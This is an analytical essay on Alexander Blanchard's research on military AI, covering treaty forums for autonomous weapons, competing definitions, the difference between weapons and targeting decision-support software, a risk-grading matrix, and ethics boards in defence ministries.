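# Alexander Blanchard on responsible military AI and its international governance

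## Who Blanchard is and where states discuss military AI

Alexander Blanchard is a senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. He writes about military uses of artificial intelligence and the international talks on governing them. Much of his work concerns autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. States still dispute the exact wording of this definition. He also writes about AI-enabled decision support systems (AI-DSS), software that informs a human's targeting decision by filtering information, making predictions or offering recommendations, but does not carry out the decision.

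According to his SIPRI staff page, *Dr Alexander Blanchard*, he studied philosophy, politics and social theory at Birmingham and took a doctorate in political theory at Queen Mary University of London. He has taught science and technology studies in Copenhagen, and before joining SIPRI he was Digital Ethics Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded that post.

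Mariarosaria Taddeo, a digital ethics researcher at Oxford and later Blanchard's co-author, had taken up a Dstl fellowship at the Turing Institute in 2020. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo* (2020), describes a two-year project on when the use of AI in defence is justifiable and who is morally responsible for what an artificial agent does. Taddeo was also to write ethical guidelines for moving such technology from research into use, so the ministry funding her work was also likely to use it.

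Blanchard writes most of his work with co-authors, who vary roughly by subject. He and Taddeo published a comparison of official definitions of AWS in 2022. In June 2025, he and Laura Bruun, a SIPRI researcher, compared AWS with AI-DSS. He writes about the diplomatic options with Netta Goussac, also at SIPRI. Their *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) drew on confidential interviews with state representatives from every UN regional group. Vincent Boulanin, who directs SIPRI's AI programme, joined Blanchard, Bruun and Goussac in writing a February 2025 SIPRI backgrounder on the trade-offs between forums.

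Blanchard also works on what happens inside military institutions. He contributed to the "Map of Practices", which SIPRI described in September 2025 as the first step towards a toolkit for keeping human agency and accountability in military AI. SIPRI's legal analysis closest to this work is mostly by his colleagues, including reports by Bruun, Goussac, Boulanin and others on legal compliance and on accountability for violations.

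### The law, and the word "responsible"

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Its rules on attacks came up repeatedly in the weapons talks, and Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) names them as distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means directing attacks at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch (2019) argued that a fully autonomous weapon would lack the judgement to weigh civilian harm against military advantage as a battle changes. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recorded in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that Russia and the United States replied that autonomy could improve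 compliance, for example by making force more precise. None of them denied that IHL applies, but they disagreed about whether it is enough.

The term "responsible AI" came into this debate from defence ministries. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, traces the military use of the phrase to the US Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy. In 2020 the department adopted five principles (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability), and NATO later adopted a similar set. In these documents "responsible" describes how armed forces should build, test and use AI, not which weapons nobody should have.

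The Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a 2024 summit in Seoul, contains the fullest list of principles that a broad group of states has endorsed (REAIM, 2024). Military AI should be lawful, ethical and "human-centric", and humans should remain accountable for its effects. Safeguards should reduce malfunction and bias. Humans should remain appropriately involved, including in judgement and control over the use of force, and the personnel involved should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. How much human involvement this requires depends on the meaning of "appropriately", which the Blueprint does not define.

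### Four places to talk

The oldest forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts particular weapons through five protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. It rests on two general rules of IHL, the bans on indiscriminate attacks and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), told diplomats in New York in May 2025 that the treaty has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, in his briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The GGE has discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017.

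The GGE is open to every party to the treaty, and other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups may take part as observers. It works by consensus, so a single party can block a result. The group cannot make law. It sends a report to the treaty's parties, who could then negotiate a new protocol (which would legally bind the states that join it), settle for a political declaration, or do nothing.

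The UN General Assembly handles disarmament through its First Committee, where all 193 member states have a seat. The Assembly can act by a two-thirds majority, so a few objectors cannot stop a resolution. Its resolutions are not binding, but states can use them to commission reports, convene consultations or open treaty negotiations. States drafted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons through the Assembly. Delegates can also discuss human rights and the spread of weapons to armed groups, which fall largely outside the Group of Governmental Experts' focus on international humanitarian law.

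The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are less formal. The Netherlands launched them in The Hague in February 2023, and companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments. The hosts decide whom to invite and did not invite Russia to the first two. Each government chooses whether to endorse the closing document, which is not legally binding. Fifty-seven governments, including China's, endorsed the 2023 call to action.

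Sixty-three states joined the Seoul Blueprint, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. China, India and Israel attended the summit but did not join. Of the three, only China had joined at the earlier summit in The Hague.

Those 63 states made modest commitments. The Blueprint has 20 points, and most of them ask states to "affirm", "recognize" or "stress" something. Only three open with the word "commit", and these concern more dialogue and more help for countries that know less about the technology. The language is firmer on nuclear weapons, where states stress that humans must keep control of all actions critical to a decision to use them. States also list AI-DSS for combat operations, AI in weapons and AI in cyber operations as possible subjects for particular attention.

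The fourth forum grew out of the Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which American diplomats presented at the Hague summit with 12 recommended practices. Few states were interested at first. US officials then revised it, dropping a passage on nuclear command and control that some governments read as legitimising nuclear weapons. The final version, of November 2023, had ten measures. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November. Vergun (2023) reported 47 endorsements weeks later in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, and by the end of 2024 there were 58.

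The full text, with commentary, is in Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*; Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop it. Endorsing states agree that they should:

- have their armed forces adopt and implement principles for responsible AI;
- take steps such as legal reviews to keep its use lawful, and consider using it to protect civilians better;
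- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications;
- minimise unintended bias;
- make sure that the personnel involved exercise appropriate care;
- keep methods, data and documentation open to audit by their own defence personnel;
- train users to know a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily;
- give each system an explicit, well-defined use;
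- test systems rigorously throughout their life cycle;
- build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

They also promise to implement these measures, to make their endorsement public and to release "appropriate information" on what they have done. The Declaration covers a very wide range of uses, from weapons to payroll software. But it doesn't ban any weapons, create any new legal duties or give states a way to check on one another. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, called the original version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

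Only endorsers attend the Declaration's meetings. At the first meeting, in Washington in March 2024, they set up working groups on technical assurance, accountability (mainly training and documentation) and oversight.

### The talks from 2013 to 2025

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons after outsiders pressed them to. Campaigners called for a ban in 2012. The following year Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to declare national moratoriums on "lethal autonomous robotics" and proposed a panel of experts to work out an international framework within a year. Brazil and France suggested taking the matter to the CCW, whose parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts. The experts first met in 2014. Blanchard and Goussac suspect that governments responded slowly because there was little public outrage, since the warnings were about predicted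 technology and the systems then in service had caused little alarm.

After three years of these meetings, the parties created the GGE. Its best-known result is a set of 11 guiding principles, agreed in 2019. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should also assess the risks of new systems and guard against terrorists acquiring them. Under the last principle added, on interaction between humans and machines, the necessary degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and its setting.

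This agreement had limits. The US delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report. The CCW's parties endorsed the principles that November but could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument, the Arms Control Association reported.

States agreed more on how rules might be structured. Under the two-tier approach, they would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL and place limits and requirements on all others. By 2024 most states, though not Russia, accepted that the first tier should include weapons whose behaviour and effects a user can neither reasonably anticipate nor control. They disagreed more about the second tier. New Zealand, Pakistan and others wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and to aim them only at objects. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom rejected such blanket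 limits, arguing that lawfulness depends on context. Support for two tiers does not settle the treaty question either, since states could use the same structure to restate existing law or to write new law.

Meanwhile, states began a second set of discussions in New York. Austria spoke for 70 states in the First Committee in 2022, and in December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, asking the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect governments' views. He reported in July 2024 and called for a legally binding instrument by 2026. A second resolution led to two days of informal consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended. The Netherlands and South Korea, the original organisers of REAIM, also brought the broader subject of military AI to the Assembly, which adopted a resolution on it in December 2024.

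In den Bosch had begun circulating what he calls the rolling text in Geneva in 2024. This draft sets out possible elements of an instrument, and he revises it after each session. He described it to the New York meeting as his "best guess". It has five parts: a working description of the weapons, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and accountability. Its possible limits include caps on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, restrictions on target types, and mechanisms that make the weapon self-destruct or deactivate.

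By 2025 the draft's central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that most states accepted the phrase but disagreed about its legal standing. Austria and Pakistan held that IHL already requires such control implicitly. The United States saw the phrase only as useful guidance on how to comply with IHL. A treaty would spell out an existing duty under Austria and Pakistan's reading, but could impose a new one under the US reading.

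In December 2025, the General Assembly passed its third resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the previous year's text, opposed this one, along with Russia, Israel and three others. The United States also voted against the new resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5. Two years earlier, it had gathered endorsements for its own Declaration.

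Neither resolution opened negotiations on a treaty. States were waiting for the outcome of the GGE's work in Geneva, where its three-year mandate was to expire at the end of 2026. The mandate required the group to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. Reaching Critical Will reported that the CCW's parties had scheduled two more sessions, in March and from late August, and a review conference for 16–20 November. At the conference, they would receive the group's report and decide whether the group should continue and whether to start negotiating.

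In September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 parties that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, though the statement did not specify a binding treaty. Others thought existing law was sufficient and wanted only further technical discussion. If the parties could not agree, supporters of an instrument could take the matter to the General Assembly, or outside the UN, as states had done with landmines and cluster munitions.

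## What counts as an autonomous weapon and how its risks could be graded

Rules on autonomous weapons need to define what they cover, and governments have offered very different definitions. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected 12 official definitions from 2012 to 2020. Ten came from states: Canada, China, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other two came from NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

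The definitions differ on autonomy, human control, the ability to adapt, and the purpose of the weapon. The US definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator is watching and can override it. The ICRC's is similar. France required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and added that such weapons did not yet exist. China's list of basic characteristics included being impossible to stop once started, so a weapon with an off switch would not meet its definition.

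The British wording required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI very unlikely to reach that threshold. It looks less remote now. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes research on combat aircraft that would take a broad goal and work out their own plan of attack.

Only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning. None of the 12 definitions specifies which steps of an attack the machine takes over. It is unclear, for instance, whether "selecting" a target in the US definition includes detecting it.

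Taddeo and Blanchard think these differences obstruct agreement because governments can back the same ban while meaning different weapons. By August 2020, 30 states had endorsed a pre-emptive ban. A government with a narrow enough definition could join them, or promise never to build such weapons, and still develop systems that other states would call autonomous. Taddeo told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that states had set their thresholds "cynically" and that some requirements were "almost sci-fi". According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use AWS against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians.

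But the political disagreement may come before the problem of definition. Tsagas (2025) recounts in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the British government has declined to adopt any official definition because one could lead to legal limits on systems it considers important for national defence. A better definition will not persuade a government that does not want one. Taddeo and Blanchard also list competing interests and a lack of political will among the causes of deadlock, so they do not claim that clearer wording would be enough to end it.

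### Two definitions, a landmine and a Patriot

Their own definition has five elements:

1. An AWS is an artificial agent that can change its internal states in pursuit of a goal, without another agent directly intervening. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, such as the values in a neural network. This element separates autonomous systems from automatic ones, which only react to a trigger. A system that follows fixed rules can still qualify.
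2. It may also be able to change the rules by which it moves from one state to another, which is to say that it may learn. Taddeo and Blanchard include this because learning makes a weapon less predictable and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. It also complicates legal review, since a weapon that keeps learning is no longer the one the lawyers examined.
3. Its purpose is to exert kinetic force against a physical entity, whether a person or an object. Lethal AWS, aimed at people, are a subset.
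4. It can "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's intervention. A weapon that does this by itself still counts if a human steers it.
5. People may operate it with or without human control. Taddeo and Blanchard separate control from autonomy because a machine that does not need a human can still have one supervising it. How much supervision it should have is a moral and political choice.

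They call the definition value-neutral, meaning that it identifies the weapons without judging which of them are acceptable.

Blanchard's SIPRI reports use a much shorter definition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and apply force to targets by itself. The definition leaves out internal states and learning, and Blanchard and Bruun add that an AWS need not contain AI.

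The two definitions can classify a landmine differently. Taddeo and Blanchard consider it automatic, and so not an AWS, because it explodes when stepped on without having a goal or changing its internal state. Blanchard and Bruun note that landmines "are sometimes classified as AWS". Their definition could include a mine if responding to a footstep counts as identifying and selecting a target. They do not develop this point, and a simple pressure mine fits poorly with their further description of AWS as recognising targets through sensors and software.

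The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is harder to classify. In "auto-fire" mode it selects a target and engages it without waiting for an operator, which makes it an AWS under the SIPRI wording and very probably under the 2022 one. In manual mode it still detects and selects the target, but an operator decides whether to fire. Under the SIPRI wording, it is no longer acting as an AWS in this mode and works more like decision support.

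The 2022 wording supports the opposite reading, because it defines an AWS by what it is "able to" do and treats human control as one way of operating it. A Patriot in manual mode would therefore remain an AWS, with a human in the loop. The "or" in "identify, select or attack" also favours this reading, though it may be a slip, since Blanchard and Taddeo later quoted the definition with "and" instead. Even with "and", the definition could cover a Patriot in manual mode, because the system can do all three once somebody changes the setting.

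If the legal category depends on the setting, outsiders need a way to know which setting a crew used. Blanchard raised this problem with the Lords committee. A UN report had identified the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, as the first AWS used in conflict, but it was unclear whether its operators had switched on the autonomous mode. He said manufacturers add to the confusion by advertising a weapon as fully autonomous and then backing away from that claim when the publicity turns bad.

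Tsagas accepts most of the 2022 definition but finds it too narrow. The words "deployed" and "kinetic force" exclude targeting software such as Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used to rank people as potential targets. Tsagas would include any system employed to identify, select, target or attack in a military, security or defence setting. He concedes that critics may find this too wide to regulate. His definition would also put Lavender and an armed drone in the same category, although Lavender produces a list and the drone can kill without anyone approving the particular target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* defines a narrower category, limited to lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions.

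### Executing a decision and informing one

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish weapons from targeting software by where each enters the targeting cycle, which they condense from several military doctrines into four phases. Commanders set overall goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and then they assess the results. In practice the phases overlap and repeat.

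AWS operate only in the third phase, while AI-DSS can contribute to all four, although their use in the first, setting goals, is still mostly an aspiration. In the second phase, software can nominate people whose movements or contacts resemble those of known suspects. In the third, it can track them. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone data to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. In the fourth, software can estimate the damage.

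In the third phase, an AWS and an AI-DSS differ in who makes the particular decision. An AWS carries out a decision that people made beforehand in general terms, such as to attack a certain type of target in a certain area, whereas an AI-DSS gives information to someone who then decides about a specific target at the time.

Suppose a system wrongly identifies a farmer as a combatant. If the system is an AWS, a commander may have activated it hours earlier. It attacks the farmer because he matches its target profile, unless it is prevented by a limit on where, when or against what it operates, or by a supervisor with a kill switch. Otherwise the error leads directly to his death, perhaps without any human ever having considered him as an individual.

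If the system is an AI-DSS, it puts the farmer's name on a list, perhaps because his phone records resemble a fighter's. An analyst can check the name against other intelligence and remove it. The farmer is harmed only if people trust the listing and act on it, so his safety depends on whether they are able and willing to challenge it.

Human operators may not catch the mistakes of an AI decision-support system, because automation bias can lead them to trust the software over their own judgement. An analyst with a long list and little time also has less chance to find a mistake. If the system wrongly matches a farmer to a target, his name may reach the strike team as an approved target without the reasons for the match. In the worst case, Blanchard and Bruun argue, operators passively approve whatever the software recommends, and the decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon system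 in practice. They give the example of Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets. Humans reportedly still authorise the strikes, but the process is built to move quickly from recommendation to attack.

This is a plausible account of how oversight could fail. Blanchard and Bruun drew on existing research and consulted experts, but they did not count how often analysts reject a recommendation. Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, as Wood and colleagues note.

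AWS and AI-DSS also raise different legal questions. The user of an AWS has to judge distinction and proportionality before activating it, and that judgement may no longer hold when the weapon strikes. For example, a road that was empty at activation may have since filled with refugees. With an AI-DSS, a human can judge at the time of the attack, but it is unsettled how far that person may rely on a machine's probabilities when the law requires judgement about a specific situation.

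States have also not settled whether AI-DSS require legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, which plainly includes AWS. The ICRC argues that these reviews should also cover AI-DSS that are built into weapons or influence how forces use them. Because targeting software depends on collecting large amounts of personal data, it also raises questions of human rights law that states have barely discussed in the AWS talks.

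Accountability is a problem for both, because investigators may be unable to explain why a complex system produced a given output, and because many designers, testers and commanders will have shaped it.

Wood and colleagues agree that the two kinds of system raise different concerns, but would go further and discuss each type separately. They describe drones with "last mile" autonomy, which a human controls until jamming cuts the link and the drone finishes the attack alone. Like the Patriot, such a drone can change category, but it may do so in mid-flight. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the boundary moves, and suggest that policymakers look at the conditions in which a system operates, what it is connected to, and who can authorise what.

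They offer states three ways to handle AI-DSS:

- Add them to the existing talks on AWS. Diplomats there have spent a decade on human control and could put that experience to use. But those talks are deliberately neutral about technology, so they might miss problems specific to AI, and AI-DSS have so many uses that the agenda could become unmanageable.
- Set up a dedicated process, either on its own or within an existing forum. It could examine surveillance and borrow from the regulation of AI in fields such as healthcare. It would also cost time and money, and might produce rules that contradict those for AWS.
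- Take no specific approach, and let broader work on military AI cover them. This is flexible, but the results would probably be too general to address particular risks.

Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three options, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend only that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed. A possible problem with separate rules is that a single Patriot missile battery might fall under two regimes, depending on how a switch is set.

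### Grading the risk

Even a perfect definition would not tell states which AWS to prohibit. The ICRC has recommended banning unpredictable ones, but predictability is a matter of degree, and an unpredictable component might do very little harm. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Blanchard, Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and Taddeo proposed a way to grade the danger AWS pose, which could help states sort them under the two-tier approach. Other schemes include a five-tier hierarchy for military AI generally, which a former US officer suggested in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2024).

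Blanchard and his co-authors adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that breaks risk down into four factors. The method could be applied, for example, to a hypothetical drone that searches for armoured vehicles along a road outside a town.

- Hazard is the source of possible harm. The drone's software might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and a larger warhead would make the mistake worse.
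- Exposure is who and what lies within reach, here the bus passengers, nearby troops and a bridge.
- Vulnerability is what makes them easier to hurt. Some residents may be too ill or too poor to leave, or may not know that the drone is there.
- Response is whatever reduces the risk, such as geographical limits, remote deactivation, audits and rules on liability.

These factors can reinforce one another, and one failure can cause others. Outside pressures also affect the risk, for example if a government rushes the drone into service before finishing its tests. Regulation also carries risks, since strict rules might block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

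Analysts then estimate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and look up the combination in a matrix. The authors offer this one as a starting point:

| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
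| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

If analysts rate an attack on a bus as "serious" and put its likelihood at 0.3, the drone's risk is high. If the army then confines the drone to a stretch of road closed to civilians and the estimate falls to 0.1, the risk becomes negligible.

But the analysts may have little basis for that 0.1, for example if they have tested the drone only in simulations. Following the risk researcher Terje Aven, the authors suggest that a weakly supported estimate in the lowest band could count the same as a well-supported one in the next band up, which would return the drone's rating to high.

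The example also exposes problems with the matrix. Few people would call a one-in-ten chance of blowing up a bus negligible, and a small change in the estimate, from 0.19 to 0.21, moves the rating from negligible to high. The authors also don't say whether the likelihood refers to one mission or to many, which affects the rating. If each mission carries an independent 0.1 chance of such an attack, the chance of at least one in ten missions is about 0.65, and the rating becomes extreme. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between the risk of a single event and the risk added up over time, and warn that a good overall record can hide unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions.

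Blanchard and his co-authors acknowledge that risk matrices have drawn criticism for years, and that two regulators could grade the same weapon differently because both rely on subjective estimates. They mention possible refinements, such as continuous scales instead of boxes, but do not choose one.

Weapons pose a further difficulty because some of the harm is intended. Braun and colleagues separate three risks: unintended harm from the system, intended harm to whatever poses a threat, and harm from the threat itself if nobody stops it. Engineers should reduce the first, but eliminating the second would leave the weapon with no purpose. A single severity scale does not separate these risks. The third risk might justify having the weapon, but it is extremely hard to calculate because it depends on what an enemy will do.

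Blanchard and his co-authors consider military benefits at a later stage, when a community decides how much risk it will tolerate. They borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. It multiplies the weapon's interference with a principle, such as distinction, by the general weight the community gives that principle. It then multiplies the importance of a competing interest in this case, such as national security, by that interest's general weight, and divides the first product by the second. If the general weights are equal, invented scores of 4 for interference and 2 for importance give a ratio of 2. A higher ratio favours protecting the principle and means less tolerance for the weapon. The outcome could be a ban, acceptance under conditions, or broad acceptance with only a voluntary code of conduct.

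The authors decline to assign real values because states have reached no consensus and any numbers could look arbitrary. Distinction is an awkward example because IHL does not let commanders set it aside for national security. The formula makes more sense for deciding how much risk of error to accept than for deciding whether to obey the rule.

Someone also has to choose the weights. Braun and colleagues explain that under the US military's safety standard, the procuring authority accepts whatever risk remains in a new system. No one has that role globally. Blanchard and his co-authors want a legitimate forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to set the threshold, but they admit that defining a global community is much harder than defining a national one. They look for common ground in IHL and in just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how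 it is right to fight. However, states already disagree about what IHL requires of autonomous weapons and would bring that disagreement into the forum.

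## What ethics can do in treaty talks and in defence institutions

In April 2024, as Austria prepared to host a conference on the ethical challenges of AWS, Blanchard argued on the ICRC's blog that a decade of talks had made little use of ethics. He began with the origins of the talks. The report by Heyns that alarmed governments in 2013 was mostly about law, but in it Heyns also made the moral objection that machines should not have the power to decide who lives and who dies, even if they could meet every legal requirement. States and campaigners have since added other concerns, for example that AWS violate the dignity of the people they target and weaken operators' capacity for moral judgement.

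Blanchard thinks that delegates have made much less progress on these ethical concerns than on legal ones. In the 2019 guiding principles, states affirmed the relevance of ethics in the preamble but left it out of the principles themselves. He gives three reasons for the slow progress.

The first is a lack of precedent. Moral concerns often start a campaign against a weapon, but diplomats usually turn them into questions of international humanitarian law (is the weapon indiscriminate?) or security (will it spread?). In the talks on autonomous weapon systems, ethics remained a separate subject, and delegates had little experience of discussing it separately.

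Second, legal argument dominates. The CCW is an instrument of IHL, and the GGE's mandate directs it to draw on legal, military and technological expertise, but not on ethics. People with moral objections therefore had to tie them to concepts that lawyers also used.

The most successful of these concepts was "meaningful human control", the idea that a person should have real influence over a use of force rather than just press a button when a machine recommends it. It emerged as common ground at the 2014 meeting of experts and then, in Blanchard's account, became a proxy for ethics in the GGE.

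Human control probably appealed to people because they could support it for different reasons. A lawyer might want a human in control so that somebody can judge whether an attack is proportionate. Someone who shares Heyns's objection wants it because they think a machine should not decide to kill, however accurate it is. If machines became better than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians, only the lawyer's reason would weaken. Delegates could avoid that disagreement as long as they talked only about control.

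Relying on a proxy weakened the role of ethics when the phrase fell out of favour. Blanchard thought that by 2024 the GGE's turn towards safeguards and the two-tier approach had made it harder to introduce a replacement. When states later argued over the rolling text's "context-appropriate human judgement and control", they were largely disputing what IHL requires.

Blanchard's third reason is that delegates often treat ethics as a fixed set of rules competing with the law, which makes governments wary that it will create extra obligations. He thinks of ethics as an open-ended enquiry into what people ought to do and why. Such an enquiry can show that a law is missing, mistaken or too vague.

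He adds that nobody can interpret law without some background beliefs about what matters. For example, the GGE increasingly treats AWS as a matter of risk management. Blanchard argues that this already implies a moral stance, because it means people have opted to use the technology and assume that it can and should be improved. Someone who thinks machines should never choose to kill a person would reject that starting point, because they would consider even a perfectly reliable AWS wrong. Blanchard wants states to recognise the choice and make it deliberately, though he does not say that risk management is a mistake. The risk matrix he and his co-authors published in 2025 also starts from managing risk and so implies the same stance, although a ban is one of its possible outcomes.

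He concludes that legal compliance alone cannot settle what role humans should have in the use of force. Even Austria and Pakistan, which interpret IHL as requiring human control, would have to explain how much it requires, and that depends partly on what they think the control is for.

### What would negotiators adopt?

A diplomat could accept all of this and still object that an open-ended enquiry produces nothing to put in a treaty. New Zealand and Pakistan's proposal that AWS target only objects is a fixed rule of the kind Blanchard worries about, but other delegations can accept, amend or reject it, which they cannot do with a call for reflection. Blanchard concedes that time for deliberation is limited in multilateral talks. He asks for a shared understanding of the role of ethics, but does not say who should develop it, how, or what they should produce.

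The best reply is that delegates need the ethical enquiry to write the rule well. Suppose two governments want to let AWS target only objects, not people. One fears that machines will mistake civilians for combatants, so it should be willing to lift the restriction if accuracy improves enough. The other thinks that being killed by a machine violates human dignity, so it should want to keep the restriction permanently. They would disagree about whether the treaty needs a review clause, and it would help them to discover this before they sign.

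This reply gives ethics a useful but modest role, and someone still has to supply the arguments. Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 SIPRI report on targeting leaves out ethical issues.

### A board and three steps

A defence ministry can set a procedure for ethical enquiry and order its staff to follow the result. Blanchard had worked on how to do this at the Turing Institute with Taddeo and Christopher Thomas. Several armed forces had published principles for AI by then, but these were too abstract for an engineer to act on. The three researchers cite a survey of software developers and students in which reading a code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to how they answered questions about ethical cases.

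Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, propose that an ethics board turn a ministry's principles into specific requirements in three steps:

1. Abstraction. The board decides how to describe the life of an AI system. An engineer studying a car's aerodynamics looks at its shape and weight, while a buyer may look at its colour, and both descriptions are correct for their purpose. The board needs a description that shows where ethical risks arise and who is accountable for them. The authors' example has six stages: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement.
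2. Interpretation. The board works out the purpose of each principle, much as some judges interpret a constitution. The authors reject a literal reading because it can defeat the purpose of a rule. They also reject relying on the drafters' intentions, as courts sometimes do with legislatures, because no elected body passed these principles. The board then writes requirements that a project must meet before it can move to the next stage.
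3. Balancing. Principles can conflict, for instance when the more robust of two systems is less transparent. The board states the conditions under which one principle takes priority over another. It can also set tolerances, which are stricter for a weapon than for supply software because a failure would do more harm.

The board would include experts on AI, law, military ethics and the ministry's own procedures, as well as representatives of civil society, technology suppliers and organisations such as the ICRC. Taddeo and colleagues want it to be independent because a ministry or its engineers might otherwise choose whichever interpretation suited them. They also want to prevent "ethics devolution", in which an institution leaves difficult moral decisions to employees who lack the expertise or resources to make them.

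Members would follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics. They would argue for their positions, consider one another's interests and look for norms whose effects everyone could accept as fair. This is a lot to expect of a general, an arms manufacturer and a humanitarian lawyer discussing a weapon, and the proposal includes no rule for resolving a deadlock.

The board would also have limited power. It would interpret principles that the ministry has written, so it may have little basis for addressing anything important the ministry left out. The ministry is supposed to treat the board's requirements as binding on each project, but the institution would decide whether the board also rules on compliance.

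### Five trade-offs in writing guidance

Some defence organisations had already written guidance to accompany their principles. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, found similar faults in three examples of this guidance. The US Defense Department's implementation plan assigns tasks to particular offices, but does not explain what to do when principles conflict. The department's Defense Innovation Unit has staff check whether they have "clearly defined tasks", without giving criteria for a good answer. Australian defence scientists offer a checklist and a risk matrix, but do not show how to derive requirements from their broad ethical headings.

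The three researchers then reviewed the wider literature on AI governance and identified five choices that can look technical but have moral consequences:

- How finely to divide the system's life. With too few stages, the guidance misses risks. With too many, staff have to apply every principle again and again, and new techniques soon make the scheme obsolete. Allies who lend one another AI systems also need compatible schemes.
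- Whom to involve, and how. A ministry can consult people and then do the ethical analysis itself, or let them take part in the analysis. Wider participation is fairer but harder to organise, and participants need information that a ministry may want to keep secret.
- What accountability is for. It can mean making people comply with standards, report what they did, submit to oversight or face consequences. A check before deployment helps with compliance, whereas a published assessment afterwards does more for transparency and public trust.
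- How to audit. Numbers such as error rates help people to anticipate how a system will behave, but they can miss what fairness means in a particular setting, and staff may start working towards the measure. Internal auditors see more, and external ones are more impartial.
- How much to disclose. Investigators may need to know how a system works, and also who built it, for what purpose and with what decisions along the way. The researchers call this second kind of transparency traceability. Where a ministry has to withhold information, it can at least publish the criteria it used to decide.

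They leave these choices to each organisation. Their discussion of participation also raises a problem for the ethics board, which depends on outsiders taking a full part in the analysis. A member without a security clearance may not learn enough about a weapon to judge it.

### Applying the method to a target-recognition tool

Taddeo and colleagues illustrate the method by applying the British principle of human-centricity to procurement. A project would need, among other things, an analysis of ethical risks and evidence that the supplier can trace its own work. They stress that these requirements are hypothetical, since no such board has written them.

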